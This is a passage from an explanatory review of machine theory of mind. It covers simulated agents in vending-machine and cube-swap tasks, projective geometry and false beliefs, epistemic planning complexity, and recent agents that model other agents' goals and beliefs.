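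| Order 2, at first assumes the rival is at order 1 | Meets the rival at the good machine, then has the ordinary one to itself | Good machine twice, alone |

The agents behaved as designed in the simulations. In both cases where the subject started with the wrong assumption, it met the rival on the first trial, worked out the rival's order and avoided the rival on the second. The agents' costs and facial expressions also matched the ranking of outcomes. The subject looked happy when it had the good machine to itself and unhappy when it met the rival.

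A higher order does not always help. Against an order-1 rival, a subject that attributes no mental states gets the best outcome twice, while an order-1 subject gets the worst outcome twice. An experimenter therefore cannot infer a participant's order from their outcomes alone and needs the whole row of choices. The four rows differ only if the participant faces both kinds of rival.

Even the whole row does not prove that an agent has theory of mind. An agent could instead follow a rule of returning to the same machine if it was alone there last time and trying the other one if it met someone. Its choices would match the third row exactly if it started at the ordinary machine, and the fourth if it started at the good one. The agent could do this without representing the rival's reasoning, so the design cannot distinguish order 2 from this simple rule.

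Changing viewpoint also matters little in this task. Anyone who knows how an agent ranks the four outcomes can work out its choice at each order from a two-by-two table, without projective geometry. Rudrauf and colleagues answer that the same agent can enter a new situation with new preferences and a new layout, so nobody has to write a reward function for each game. They also quote the economist Colin Camerer, who doubts that real players think in tables. But the preferences largely serve as a reward function. The geometry would matter more in a task with machines at unequal distances.

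### Working out the rival's order

The subject has to keep track of a rival it cannot see. From the moment the doors close, it imagines two versions of the rival, one at order 0 and one at order 1, and moves each forward step by step. If it later sees the rival, it measures how far each imagined version is from the real one.

Call these distances d₀ and d₁, and let p be the probability that the subject gives to order 1. Its expected error is

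(1 − p)d₀ + p d₁

If this error is too large, the subject looks for the value of p that makes it as small as possible.

Suppose the subject assigns a probability p of only 0.2 to the rival being at order 1. It goes to the ordinary machine, expecting to be alone, and finds the rival there. The imagined order-0 rival is at the good machine, 12 metres from the real rival, while the imagined order-1 rival is only 1 metre away from the real rival. The expected error is therefore 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 1 = 9.8 metres. This error is linear in p, so its minimum is always at one end of the range, in this case p = 1, where the error is 1 metre. The subject therefore becomes certain that the rival is at order 1, and on the next trial it goes to the good machine.

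This method always adopts the order with the smaller error, however small the difference. Distances of 6 and 5.5 metres would also make the subject certain, although neither imagined rival would be close to the real one. By contrast, if the subject thought the rival's observed position was four times as likely at order 1 as at order 0, Bayes' rule would only raise the probability of order 1 from 0.2 to 0.5, leaving the subject undecided.

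One observation is enough because the simulation has no noise. The two agents have the same preferences and use the same algorithm, so once the subject has the right order, it predicts the rival's path perfectly.

The method also relies on the rival not learning. Suppose two order-2 agents each start by assuming the other is at order 0. They meet at the ordinary machine, and each concludes the other is at order 1. They then both go to the good machine, meet again, and return to assuming order 0. Since each agent considers only its latest observation, they could go on like this forever.

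The adaptive agent that Mu and colleagues built imagines partners at orders 0, 1 and 2, predicts a move for each and records which predictions were wrong. In one version, it acts on the prediction for the imagined partner with the fewest errors. In another, it multiplies an imagined partner's weight by about 0.37 after each error, then picks a partner at random in proportion to the weights. If two candidates start with equal weights, the second has a 73% chance of being picked after one error by the first, and a 95% chance after three. The random choice could break the deadlock between two learners.

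Even with its crude rule, the vending-machine subject can go for a period without information about its rival and then find out that it was wrong about how the rival reasons. The robots could revise what they thought a rival liked or where they thought it was, but not how they thought it reasoned.

### A rival that likes the subject

Rudrauf and colleagues added a second experiment for the 2023 version, in which the subject is unsure of the rival's order and feelings. The subject dislikes the rival and assumes the dislike is mutual, but the rival likes the subject and wants to be near it. If the two meet, the subject can use the rival's position, orientation and facial expression to revise its assumptions about both order and feelings. The subject can reason up to order 3 and the rival up to order 2.

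| Rival's order | Subject's first guess | Where they go | What the subject believes afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Different machines | Right about the order, wrong about the feelings |
| 1 | 0 | Different machines | Wrong about both |
| 2 | 0 | Both to the ordinary machine | Right about both |
| 1 | 1 | Both to the good machine | Right about both, but the order was its first guess |
| 2 | 1 | Different machines | Wrong about both |

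In the third case, the rival predicts that the subject will go to the ordinary machine to avoid it, and goes there to be with the subject. The subject could not infer the rival's motive from its position alone, because an order-1 rival that disliked the subject would have gone there too. But this rival looks pleased, so the subject concludes that the rival likes it and that the rival reasons at order 2. On the second trial, the subject gets the good machine to itself.

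In the fourth case, the subject learns that the rival is friendly toward it but cannot check the rival's order. A friendly rival would go to the good machine at order 0 because the coffee is better there, and at order 1 because it also expects to find the subject there. Rudrauf and colleagues call the problem undecidable, and the subject keeps its first guess.

In the other three cases, the subject is alone, as it expected to be, so it has no reason to revise anything. It predicts the rival's destination correctly each time, but is always wrong about the rival's feelings and, in two cases, about the rival's order. Its correct predictions are therefore weak evidence that it understands the rival, as in Dennett's argument about true beliefs.

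Rudrauf and colleagues suggest that an agent could handle the two questions separately, first watching others from a distance to learn what they like, then interacting with them to find out how they reason. They also propose simulating a planned experiment many times to see which combinations of preferences and orders it could tell apart.

The third case also depends on the rival showing how it really feels. In their 2023 review, Rudrauf and colleagues describe newer agents that can choose which emotion to express. One agent disliked another but smiled at it because it gave weight to the other's feelings. The other agent came closer if it noticed only the smile, and moved away if it also considered signs that are hard to fake, such as wide pupils, pale skin and sweat.

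### From virtual humans to people

Rudrauf and colleagues eventually want to put a person in the rival's place, with the subject acting as a virtual psychologist. They reason that if one PCM agent can assess another correctly, it should be able to assess a person too. The simulations give little support for this step, because one of the two hypotheses the subject tests is always the program that controls the rival. A person might go to the ordinary machine out of habit, or because they prefer its coffee, and the subject would still assign them an order.

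The researchers' own check on preferences shows how this could go wrong. They varied the preferences of an order-1 subject that correctly expected its rival to be at the good machine. The subject still went there if it liked that machine enough or didn't much mind the rival. A person who did the same would look like an order-0 agent despite having predicted the rival correctly.

No humans took part in either experiment. In 2021, Rudrauf and colleagues nevertheless called their virtual humans "a good sampler" of how real people would behave in the task. The 2023 version makes the more modest claim that the agents behave rationally, given their preferences and orders. In the review published later that year, tests of the model of social behaviour on people were still only planned.

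Other researchers have used much more data to estimate people's orders from their choices. *Game Theory of Mind* (Yoshida, Dolan and Friston, 2008), a board-game study that Rudrauf and colleagues cite, compared models of players who make inferences about each other with models of players who don't. The vending-machine experiment has no such comparison to show whether someone was just avoiding the place where they last met a rival.

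*The Social Bayesian Brain* also offers a precedent, a hide-and-seek experiment in which researchers used one model both to choose the artificial opponents' moves and to analyse the participants' choices. In a related experiment, *Social behavioural adaptation in Autism*, 24 autistic adults and 24 others each played 16 games of 60 rounds. Three of the four types of opponent used theory of mind of order 0, 1 or 2, and the fourth followed a biased random sequence. Participants thought they were looking for a hidden character in half the games and choosing between slot machines in the other half. This let the researchers check whether people played differently when they believed they had an opponent.

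The PCM agents are still too slow for many live experiments of this sort. They would also need motion capture, eye tracking and a way to read facial expressions, so that they could observe a person as they now observe each other.

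## What a false belief needs beyond a change of viewpoint

In the cube-swap experiment, the subject used a stored location to predict its rival's mistake. No change of viewpoint alone could have produced that prediction. Rudrauf and colleagues do not prove this, but it follows from a standard theorem of projective geometry.

### Five landmarks

Suppose a cube stands on the right side of a room and the rival believes it is on the left, but is right about everything else, including the walls, the door and the lamp. The subject would need a projective transformation that moves the cube to the left and leaves the rest of the room in place to express this belief as a change of viewpoint.

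No projective transformation can move the cube while leaving five landmarks in general position where they are. *The Fundamental Theorems of Affine and Projective Geometry Revisited* (Artstein-Avidan and Slomka, 2016) states that, in n dimensions, exactly one projective transformation takes a set of n + 2 points in general position to another such set, point by point. In three dimensions, this means five points, no four of them in one plane. The identity, which moves nothing, leaves all five landmarks in place, so it is the only projective transformation that does, and it leaves the cube in place too.

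A rectangular room has five suitable landmarks: one corner of the floor, the three corners that share an edge with it, and the ceiling corner diagonally opposite the first.

The proof uses the four-number coordinates in which all multiples represent the same point. Let p₁ to p₄ be the coordinates of four landmarks. A matrix M that fixes these points can only multiply each one's coordinates by some number, so Mpᵢ = λᵢpᵢ. The fifth landmark is a combination of the other four, p₅ = a₁p₁ + a₂p₂ + a₃p₃ + a₄p₄. None of the a's is zero, or p₅ would lie in a plane with three of the others. Applying M gives

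Mp₅ = a₁λ₁p₁ + a₂λ₂p₂ + a₃λ₃p₃ + a₄λ₄p₄

M also fixes the fifth landmark, so Mp₅ must be a multiple of p₅, which requires all four λs to be equal. M therefore multiplies the homogeneous coordinates of every point in the room by the same number, so no point moves.

A more unusual change of viewpoint would not help either. Artstein-Avidan and Slomka also give a better-known related theorem, which states that any map of projective space taking every line to a line must be a projective transformation. Any re-description that moved only the cube would therefore have to bend some straight lines.

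### Mistakes that a change of frame can express

If the landmarks may move, reflecting the room about its middle puts the cube on the left. But it also moves the door to the other side, and the rival has no false belief about the door.

The reflection would work in a simple enough scene. If the floor holds only two identical cubes and both robots stand midway between them, a reflection swaps the cubes and leaves the robots where they are. But the subject would still have to know when to apply it, and it can't tell from the present layout, which is the same whether or not the rival watched the cubes being swapped.

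A change of frame can represent an agent's mistake about its own position. The Cozmo robots tracked their positions partly by the movement of their wheels. If a wheel slips, a robot might believe it is half a metre to the left of where it is, and it will then misjudge the position of every object in the room by the same half metre. A single shift describes all these errors, though an observer still has to find out how large the shift is and remember which robot it applies to.

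Some false beliefs are not about position. A projective transformation maps points one to one, so it cannot add an object that the rival wrongly thinks exists or change what the rival thinks is in a bag.

A programmer could also apply one transformation to the cube and another to everything else. That would give the right answer, but the cube's separate transformation would just be another way of storing a location.

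### What the viewpoint contributes

Changing viewpoint still helps the subject work out who could see an event. To find out whether the rival saw the swap, the subject has to reconstruct the rival's view at that moment, based on where everything was.

The PCM's formula for sensory uncertainty takes into account an object's distance and how far it lies from the centre of view, but not whether anything blocks the view. A cube hidden behind a wall therefore gets the same uncertainty as a visible one at the same distance and angle. Rudrauf and colleagues mention obstructions when they define level-1 perspective-taking, but their experiments did not need the formula to include them, because the rival missed the cube swap by facing away, and closed doors hid the agents at the vending machines.

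The formula is also unsuitable as the probability that an agent notices something. For an object ten units straight ahead, it gives a certainty of only 0.2. If the subject took that as the chance that the rival noticed the swap, it would expect the rival to miss four out of five swaps straight ahead at that distance.

A line-of-sight test would be a simple addition. If the rival is at (0, 0) on the floor and the cube is at (6, 2), the line between them passes through (3, 1), so a tall enough pillar there hides the cube. The test needs only the solid shapes that the PCM agents already store.

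Once the subject has attributed to the rival a belief about where the cube is, it can also work out how a cube at that location would look from the rival's position. In the earlier example, an object that an agent likes at 0.9 had a perceived value of 0.60 from 10 metres and 0.54 from 40 metres. If the rival believes the cube is 10 metres away when it is really 40, the subject should use 0.60 to predict how strongly the rival is drawn to it. By repeating the calculation for each point on the rival's route, the subject can predict when the rival will discover its mistake.

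### Five further parts

To plan around a false belief, an agent needs several things that the transformation does not supply.

| Part | What it does | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Attributed belief record | Stores where the rival takes the cube to be | The subject expects the rival to go to the cube's real location |
| Rule for who observed what | Determines which changes enter the record | The subject assumes that the rival knows of every change, or of none |
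| Persistence of outdated beliefs | Keeps an entry until the rival gets new evidence | The subject treats the rival as having no belief about the cube, or as knowing the truth once it turns back |
| Planner that uses both descriptions | Predicts the rival's action from the record, and the subject's own outcome from its world model | The subject goes to the wrong place itself, or expects the rival's mistaken plan to succeed |
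| Revision after surprise | Changes the record when the rival finds out, or does something unexpected | The subject relies on a mistake that the rival has already corrected |

The record needs a starting point. Cuzzolin proposes the principle that a machine without evidence about another agent should simulate it using its own thinking process. This suggests starting the record as a copy of the machine's own beliefs, which is the simulationists' default. The observation rule must then correct that copy after a swap the other agent did not see.

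Sight is only one source of beliefs. Gurney and Marsella (2026), in *The Theory of Mind Utility*, argue that inferring a belief means reconstructing what a person encountered, in what order, from whom, and how credible it was. In one of their examples, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". Sam, who cannot see inside, will believe the label. But if a friend she trusts has told her that the bag contains popcorn and to ignore the label, she will believe the friend, even though her view of the bag is the same.

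Gurney and Marsella contrast this approach with simulation theory because it builds the other person's beliefs from that person's history instead of using the reasoner's perspective as the model. An agent could combine the two by reconstructing Sam's beliefs from her history and then running its own planner on them to predict what she will do. Gurney and Marsella leave predicting actions to later processes that use their theory's output.

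The planner has to predict the rival's action and its outcome separately, because the rival chooses the action based on its beliefs but carries it out in the real world. If the rival wrongly believes that a door is unlocked, the subject should use the record to predict that the rival will try the door, and its own world model to predict that the door won't open. If it used the record for both, it would expect the rival to walk through.

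The PCM program also separates choosing a move from carrying it out. After the agents choose, another routine carries out their moves in the simulated world, where an obstacle can stop an agent that did not foresee it.

Surprise can mean that the rival has found out the truth, or that the record was wrong from the start. Suppose the rival was facing away during the swap but then goes straight to the cube's real location. It may have heard the cubes move, or another agent may have told it. In Gurney and Marsella's theory, the reasoner scores each explanation by how well it fits the behaviour, from 0 to 1. Their reference program combines the scores into an overall confidence,

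C = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)…

Scores of 0.5 and 0.6 give a confidence of 0.8. Gurney and Marsella point out that this confidence measures whether the behaviour is intelligible, not whether the best explanation is correct. If the confidence stays too low, the reasoner rejects the explanations, and the failure influences its later attempts. The program shows that their definitions are consistent with one another, but not that people reason this way.

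### Deciding whether to go

Suppose reaching the cube alone is worth 1 to the subject, meeting the rival there is worth −1, and staying away is worth 0. The rival saw the swap with probability p. If it did, it will go to the cube's real location, and if it did not, it will go to the old one. The expected value of going is

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−1) = 1 − 2p

so the subject should go if p is below one half. The reconstructed view at the time of the swap helps it estimate p, but the threshold comes from the payoffs.

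With these payoffs, the subject does just as well if it rounds p to yes or no. If meeting the rival instead has a payoff of −3, the threshold falls to one quarter. A subject that rounds a p of 0.4 down to "the rival did not see" will then go, even though the expected value of going is 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6.

The subject could also find out more before it decides. If it could learn for certain whether the rival saw the swap, it would go only when the rival had not, for an expected value of 1 − p. At p = 0.5, that is 0.5, compared with 0 for either going or staying without the information. At p = 0.1, the information adds only 0.1, because the subject would usually be right to go anyway.

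A mistaken rival may also discover its error and reach the cube in time to meet the subject. If the chance of this is d, the probability of a meeting rises to p + (1 − p)d. With p = 0.2 and d = 0.3, that probability is 0.44, and going is still slightly better than staying away. With d = 0.5 it is 0.6, and the subject should stay away even though the rival is probably mistaken.

### Exploiting, causing and correcting a false belief

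In this decision, the subject takes the rival's belief as given. To cause a false belief, it has to choose actions for their effect on the record. Suppose the subject can move the cube itself. If it moves the cube while the rival is watching, p might be 0.9, and the subject should then stay away, which has a value of 0. If it waits until the rival turns round, p might be 0.1, and going has a value of 0.8. To find this plan, the subject must apply its observation rule to events that have not happened yet.

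Correcting a false belief requires the same ability but serves a different goal. Suppose the other agent is a partner, and the subject gains 1 if the partner reaches the cube. Without being told about the swap, the partner gets there only if it saw the swap, which has probability p. If telling the partner reduces the subject's reward by 0.2 and the partner will believe what it hears, the subject should tell it whenever p is below 0.8. At p = 0.1, the subject would use the same record to take advantage of a rival or to decide to inform a partner.

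The PCM robots could only exploit false beliefs about the cubes, because the model assumes that agents cannot move objects.

### Epistemic planning

Epistemic planning is the study of plans whose actions and goals can involve what agents know or believe. Much of it uses dynamic epistemic logic, which Baltag, Moss and Solecki introduced in 1998. This logic describes a situation as a set of possible worlds, one of them marked as actual. Each agent has arrows that lead from each world to the worlds the agent considers possible there. The agent believes whatever is true in all of those worlds.

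Before the cube swap, for example, there is one world, in which the cube is on the left, and both agents' arrows loop back to it. The logic represents the swap with two possible events, one in which the cubes change places and one in which nothing happens. The subject is watching and knows the swap happened, but the rival is facing away and thinks nothing happened.

Combining the old world with the two events gives two new worlds. The cube is on the right in the actual world and still on the left in the other.

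| From this world | The subject's arrow leads to | The rival's arrow leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Cube on the right (actual) | Cube on the right | Cube on the left |
| Cube on the left | Cube on the left | Cube on the left |

From the actual world, the rival's arrow leads to the left-hand world, so the rival believes the cube is on the left. Following the subject's arrow and then the rival's shows that the subject knows about this mistake. Following the rival's arrow and then the subject's shows that the rival thinks the subject also believes the cube is on the left. The programmer specified only what each agent could tell about the event, which a line-of-sight test could supply, and all these beliefs were derived from that.

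Outdated beliefs persist automatically, because the rival's arrow stays where it is until a new event changes it. Surprise is harder to model, because if the rival now sees the cube on the right, the basic update rule removes the only world the rival considered possible. With no worlds left, the rival counts as believing everything, including contradictions. Logicians can avoid this by ranking worlds by plausibility, so that a surprised agent falls back on a possibility it had thought unlikely.

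Planning then means searching for a sequence of events that makes a statement true, such as "the subject is at the cube and the rival believes that the cube is elsewhere". Many planners first translate the problem into an ordinary one without beliefs, for example by listing every possible statement about who knows what, but this list grows exponentially.

Hu, Miller and Lipovetzky (2019), in *What you get is what you see*, avoid the list with an approach called planning with perspectives. Their planner handles actions and goals in the usual way, but calls an external function to check what an agent knows. The function defines what each agent sees, and a programmer can replace it without changing the planner. In principle, it could include a PCM-style change of frame with a line-of-sight test. But to handle the rival's false belief, the function would also need the earlier states, or a stored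 summary of them, because the present state alone doesn't show what the rival saw before the swap.

### What nesting costs

The number of situations a planner must distinguish grows quickly with the depth of nested beliefs. Suppose there are two agents and one cube, which is on the left or the right, and that each agent knows its own beliefs and has consistent ones.

| Depth of nesting | What the planner distinguishes | Number of situations |
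|---|---|---|
| 0 | Where the cube is | 2 |
| 1 | Also whether each agent believes left, believes right or is unsure | 18 |
| 2 | Also what each believes about the other's belief | 7,938 |
| 3 | Also what each believes about those beliefs | About 10⁷⁶ |

At depth 1, there are two locations and three attitudes for each agent, so there are 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 situations. At depth 2, there are six combinations of the cube's location and the other agent's attitude. An agent may regard any non-empty set of these combinations as possible, which gives 63 options per agent and 2 × 63 × 63 = 7,938 situations. With each further level, the previous number of options per agent becomes part of an exponent.

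Without a limit on nesting or on the length of plans, no algorithm can always determine whether a plan exists. *A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning* (2017) reports that this holds even with two agents and actions that change only beliefs. Unobserved events can keep adding worlds, as the swap did, so a planning problem can simulate any computer program. Changing the logic does not by itself make the problem decidable. *A Semantic Approach to Decidability in Epistemic Planning (Extended Version)* (2023) lists it as undecidable both in S5, the usual logic of knowledge, and in weaker logics such as K45, which allow false beliefs.

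Restricting the actions can help. What matters most is whether an event's precondition, the condition under which it can happen, mentions beliefs.

| Preconditions mention | Can actions change physical facts? | Can an algorithm always decide whether a plan exists? |
|---|---|---|
| Physical facts only | No | Yes, with an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the problem |
| Physical facts only | Yes | Yes, but the known time limit is a tower of n + 1 exponentials for a goal of depth n |
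| Beliefs about physical facts | Yes | No |
| Beliefs about physical facts | No | No |

*A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning* gives the limits on memory and time. The question in the last row was the hardest to settle. *Reachability Games in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2019) described it as open for years, and *An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem* (2026) resolved it.

The cube swap belongs in the second row because its precondition is physical. The rival goes left only if it believes that the cube is on the left, so the precondition of that move mentions a belief, which puts it in the third row. The subject needs the rival's move to exploit the false belief, but including it takes the problem out of the class that an algorithm is known to decide.

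This does not make any particular cube swap unsolvable. An agent that considers only plans of up to three steps, as the PCM robots did, can try them all, but if they all fail, it cannot rule out that a longer plan would work.

*Depth-Bounded Epistemic Planning* (2024) limits the planner's depth of reasoning instead. Its algorithm merges worlds that differ only in beliefs nested more deeply than the planner can consider. With a fixed depth and finitely many agents and facts, only finitely many situations remain, however long the plans are. A planner limited to depth 1 can aim to make the rival believe that the cube is on the left, but not to make the rival believe that the subject believes this too, which a more elaborate deception might require.

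## Agents that keep a separate record of what others believe

The PCM program represents a rival's false belief by storing a second location for one cube. An agent in a busier world needs a record of what another agent believes about the whole scene, and a way to plan with it. Several research groups tried to build such agents in 2025. Like earlier programmers, they had to decide how much of an agent's own machinery to reuse for modeling other agents.

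### Theory and simulation as ways to write a program

Harbers, van den Bosch and Meyer (2012), in *Modeling agents with a theory of mind*, compared theory-theory and simulation theory as designs for virtual characters that help train people for firefighting and crisis management. Suppose a trainee responds slowly to an alarm because she is still choosing a strategy. A virtual colleague with a theory of mind might conclude that she thinks the incident is minor, and so take its time too. If it can explain its reasoning afterwards, she learns how her hesitation looked to others.

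The characters were belief-desire-intention agents, which store beliefs and goals explicitly and use them to select plans. To give such an agent a theory-theory, a programmer can write extra rules about what people with certain beliefs and goals will do. A simulating agent instead applies its own plan-selection rules to the beliefs and goals it attributes to the trainee. Harbers and colleagues preferred agents with either kind of theory of mind to agents with none, and found that simulation had advantages for developing agents. One is probably that a programmer who changes the agent's own rules doesn't also have to update a separate set of rules about other people. This is a good reason to design software this way, but it isn't evidence that people understand each other by simulation.

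Cuzzolin finds that almost all work on machine theory of mind adopts one approach or the other, though the two combine easily in software. In PsychSim, a platform for simulating social situations, an agent stores a model of every other agent, including that agent's supposed beliefs and rewards. It runs its own decision algorithm on each model to predict what that agent will do. Gurney, Marsella and colleagues (2021) explain in *Operationalizing Theories of Theory of Mind* that these models are usually simpler than the one the agent uses for itself. To allow for the resulting errors, the agent expects others to favour better options without always choosing the best. The platform also provides a form of quarantine by letting information pass between the models only along specified links. But a PsychSim agent always assumes that others pursue rewards, so even when somebody acts at random, it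 looks for the goals that best fit the behaviour.

### Inferring a goal with one's own policy

The agents in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu, Denton and colleagues, 2018) use a neural network instead of rules written by a programmer. The network learns through reinforcement learning, trying actions and adjusting to the rewards. Its inputs are the current scene, the agent's own goal and the agent's guess at the other agent's goal, and it outputs a probability for each possible action.

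To guess the other agent's goal, the agent feeds the scene into the same network with the two agents' roles exchanged. It then searches for the goal that would make the other's last move most likely. Suppose the network gives a step left a probability of 0.7 if the goal is orange coins, but only 0.1 if the goal is cyan or red ones. When the other agent steps left, the agent shifts its guess towards orange. In most of the experiments, the agent made ten such adjustments after each move and then acted on its single best guess. Inferring goals this way resembles Gordon's later proposal that people run their own planning system in reverse.

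In one test, two agents collect coins of three colours, with four coins of each. Each agent has a target colour that the other doesn't know. To calculate their shared reward, the number of coins they collect in each colour is squared, then the squares for the two target colours are added and the square for the third is subtracted. Collecting all eight coins in the target colours and no others earns them 4² + 4² = 32. Taking the other four as well reduces the reward to 16. An agent therefore has to work out its partner's target colour.

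Agents that used their own network to infer their partner's goals collected clearly more coins in the partner's colour than in the penalized colour, while agents without this method collected the two equally often. Some of the agents without it had learned to predict their partner's next move and were right about half the time, but they still couldn't tell which coins the partner wanted.

The method also helped in a competitive game, where two agents needed some of the same scarce ingredients. Agents that inferred goals won about 75–80% of games against agents that didn't, but lost by a large margin to agents that had been told their opponent's goal. The advantage was smaller in a third game, where one agent had to hold down a switch while the other walked through a door. In this game, an agent can simulate its partner only after it has learned to play both roles itself. Across the three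 games, agents settled on the right goal in roughly 60–80% of episodes.

The method builds in an egocentric error. The network's third input normally holds an uncertain guess about the other agent's goal. When an agent simulates its partner, it fills that input with its own true goal, so the simulated partner knows a goal that the real partner has to guess. The real partner may well guess wrong, but the agent has nowhere to record this. Both agents see the whole grid, so neither can be wrong about where things are. These agents deal with hidden goals, and the only change of viewpoint they need is to swap which agent counts as "me".

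### An imagined walk to someone else's position

In *Perspective-Shifted Neuro-Symbolic World Models*, Alcedo, Lima and Alami (2025) simulated a robot following a person through an unfamiliar building, represented as a nine-by-nine grid. The robot sees only a five-by-five block of the grid, and the person sees a different part. The person is heading for a goal whose location the robot doesn't know.

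The robot's world model is a neural network that summarizes what the robot sees in eight variables, each with eight possible values, and stores a probability for each value. The researchers call the model neuro-symbolic because a neural network learns to describe the world in discrete symbols. The network learns variables that let it reconstruct the scene, predict the effect of an action, and work out which action led from one scene to the next. No programmer decides what each variable stands for, whereas in the PCM robots a programmer chose the numbers that represented a cube's position. The network trained on about 300,000 steps, with half the episodes from random wandering and half from efficient routes planned with the full map.

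To estimate what the person believes, the robot uses a *perspective-shift operator*, Φ:

b̃ = Φ(b, x, M)

Here b is the robot's own current belief, x describes the person's situation as the robot sees it, and M is the learned world model. The robot imagines moving to where the person is, one action at a time, and uses M to predict how its belief would change after each action. The belief it predicts it would have on arrival, b̃, is its estimate of the person's belief. A PCM agent would instead compute the person's viewpoint from a shared map, which this robot doesn't have.

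This way of changing viewpoint gets less reliable as the imagined route gets longer. If the person stands three squares ahead and faces the same way as the robot, the robot imagines three steps. If she faces the robot, it must also imagine two quarter turns. If each imagined action leaves a given variable correct with probability 0.95, the variable is correct with probability 0.86 after three actions and 0.77 after five. Alcedo and colleagues report that predictions became noisier after certain actions, and that the robot sometimes imagined goals that weren't there or put walls in the wrong place. The extra turns would also take extra time. Adults likewise slow down as the angle between viewpoints grows, so this method is closer to what they do than a single matrix multiplication is.

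Alcedo and colleagues treat the person's belief as an *influence*, a hidden variable that affects what happens near the robot. Suppose the person would turn right with probability 0.9 if she could see the exit there, and with probability 0.3 if she couldn't. If the robot thinks there is a 0.7 chance that she sees it, the probability that she turns right is

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.72

In principle, the robot could plan by computing such sums for each possible move. In the experiment, it looks ahead to estimate what the person believes, but chooses its own move without searching ahead. A second network takes the robot's belief and its estimate of the person's belief, and gives a value for each action. The network learns these values by reinforcement learning, with rewards for seeing the person and staying near her, penalties for collisions, and a large bonus when she reaches her goal.

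Alcedo and colleagues compared the robot that used the perspective-shift operator with one that had direct access to the person's internal state and one that received random values instead of an estimate. They trained five policies for each robot. The robot with the operator earned substantially more reward than the one with random values and came closer to the one with direct access. The results are reported as learning curves, without success rates.

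Random values make a weak comparison because they may interfere with the network as well as providing no information. A better comparison would be a robot that received a second copy of its own belief. If that robot did equally well, the change of perspective would have contributed nothing.

The robot also keeps no lasting record of the person's belief. It recomputes its estimate from its own current belief, and it uses random values when the person is out of view. If Sally left the room, the robot would lose its estimate of her belief just before that belief became false. When she came back, it would attribute to her whatever it could imagine seeing from the doorway. The operator can therefore represent what someone cannot currently see, but it cannot preserve an outdated belief, and Alcedo and colleagues did not test such a case.

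### Two sets of beliefs in one planning tree

Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference*, gave their agent the lasting record that the person-following robot lacks. Active inference is an approach to perception and planning that grew out of Friston's free-energy principle. An agent imagines what it would observe after an action and scores the action by its *expected free energy*. For a single step, this is the average over possible observations, o, of

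−ln P(o|C) − D(Q(s|o)‖Q(s))

The first term is low when the agent expects observations that fit its preferences, C. The second subtracts the action's epistemic value, so the agent also favours actions that reduce its uncertainty about the state of the world, s. For longer plans, the agent adds the expected free energy of the steps that follow. It chooses an action with probability proportional to e^(−G), where G is the action's score, so actions with lower scores are more likely. If its only two options score 1 and 3, it picks the first with probability 0.88.

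An agent with theory of mind, which Pitliya and colleagues call the focal agent, keeps four sets of beliefs when there is one other agent.

| Beliefs about | The focal agent's own version | The version it attributes to the other agent |
|---|---|---|
| Oneself | Where I am | Where the other agent is |
| The world | Where the other agent is, and what lies where | Where the other thinks I am, and what it thinks lies where |

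The focal agent can combine these sets in different ways. Suppose Sally stands at the basket after Anne has moved the chocolate. If the agent combines Sally's position with its own beliefs, it predicts that she will see an empty basket. If it combines her position with the beliefs it attributes to her, it infers that she expects to see the chocolate. The agent can therefore represent both Sally's mistake and when she will discover it.

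The planner builds a tree of possible futures. At each step, it goes through five stages:

1. It works out which actions the other agent is likely to choose, given the beliefs and goals it attributes to that agent.
2. For each of these actions, it revises its own expectations about the world and scores its own possible replies.
3. It considers what it would then observe, and what it would believe as a result.
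4. It considers what the other agent would observe, and updates the beliefs it attributes to that agent.
5. It passes the scores back up the tree and averages over the other agent's likely actions to choose its own.

The planner looks another step ahead by repeating the first four stages from the end of each branch before passing the scores back. Two agents with nine actions each have 81 joint moves at every step and 531,441 sequences over three steps, not counting the branches for what each agent might observe. The planner therefore drops unlikely actions and observations during the search.

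The focal agent simulates the other agent by applying the same scoring method it uses for itself to the other's beliefs and preferences. It stores these separately from its own, along with a model of how the other agent expects the world to work, which can differ from the focal agent's model. The PCM robots also used one procedure for both agents, but predicted the other's replies with a simpler version that looked only one move ahead.

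The second stage may be a weak point in the separation. After predicting how an action would change the other agent's beliefs, the focal agent applies that change to its own beliefs about the world. This shortcut is sensible if the two agents agree about their surroundings. But if the other agent is mistaken about what its action will do, part of the mistake could enter the focal agent's own plan. Pitliya and colleagues did not test a case where this could happen.

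### Collisions and apples

Pitliya and colleagues ran two tests on a three-by-three grid. In the first, a red and a purple agent start in opposite corners, and each one's goal is to reach the other's corner. The shortest route for each is two diagonal moves through the centre. If they try to enter the same square, they get stuck permanently.

When neither agent had theory of mind, both moved to the centre and got stuck. When the red agent had theory of mind, it predicted that the purple agent would go through the centre and took a longer route round the edge, so both arrived. The researchers had given the agents no preference for avoiding collisions as such.

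The purple agent behaved the same way in both runs, so the outcomes differed because the red agent predicted its move better. But the agents without theory of mind predicted poorly because they assumed that the other agent, whose position they could see, would choose among its available moves at random. From a corner, that gives the centre a probability of only one in four. A red agent that simply assumed others take the shortest path to their goals would also have expected purple in the centre. Because both agents could see each other's position, red could avoid the collision without representing any difference between their beliefs.

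In the second test, the agents look for apples. The top and bottom rows are orchard, where each bare square has a 25% chance of producing an apple at each step. Both agents know of one apple in the bottom right-hand corner and start at the same distance from it, but only one of them can eat it. Without theory of mind, both went for it and the purple agent got it. With theory of mind, the red agent expected purple to take the known apple, so it gave a probability of 0.95 to looking in another part of the orchard. It went there and found an apple, and both agents ate.

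Red was partly lucky, since a square that starts bare has about a 58% chance (1 − 0.75³) of having grown an apple after three steps. Pitliya and colleagues show single runs and leave averages over many runs to future work. They also leave open what happens when both agents have theory of mind. If each expected the other to go for the known apple, both might leave it alone, just as two order-1 agents would both avoid the better vending machine.

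Pitliya and colleagues gave the focal agent the other agent's goals and had it track beliefs, whereas Raileanu's agents had to infer goals and kept no record of beliefs. In the apple test, the agents began with the same information but could learn different things as they explored, because each could see only what was on its own square. Neither came to hold a false belief that the other could exploit or correct. The four sets of beliefs could represent the Sally-Anne task, but the researchers did not run it.

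### Minecraft worlds within Minecraft worlds

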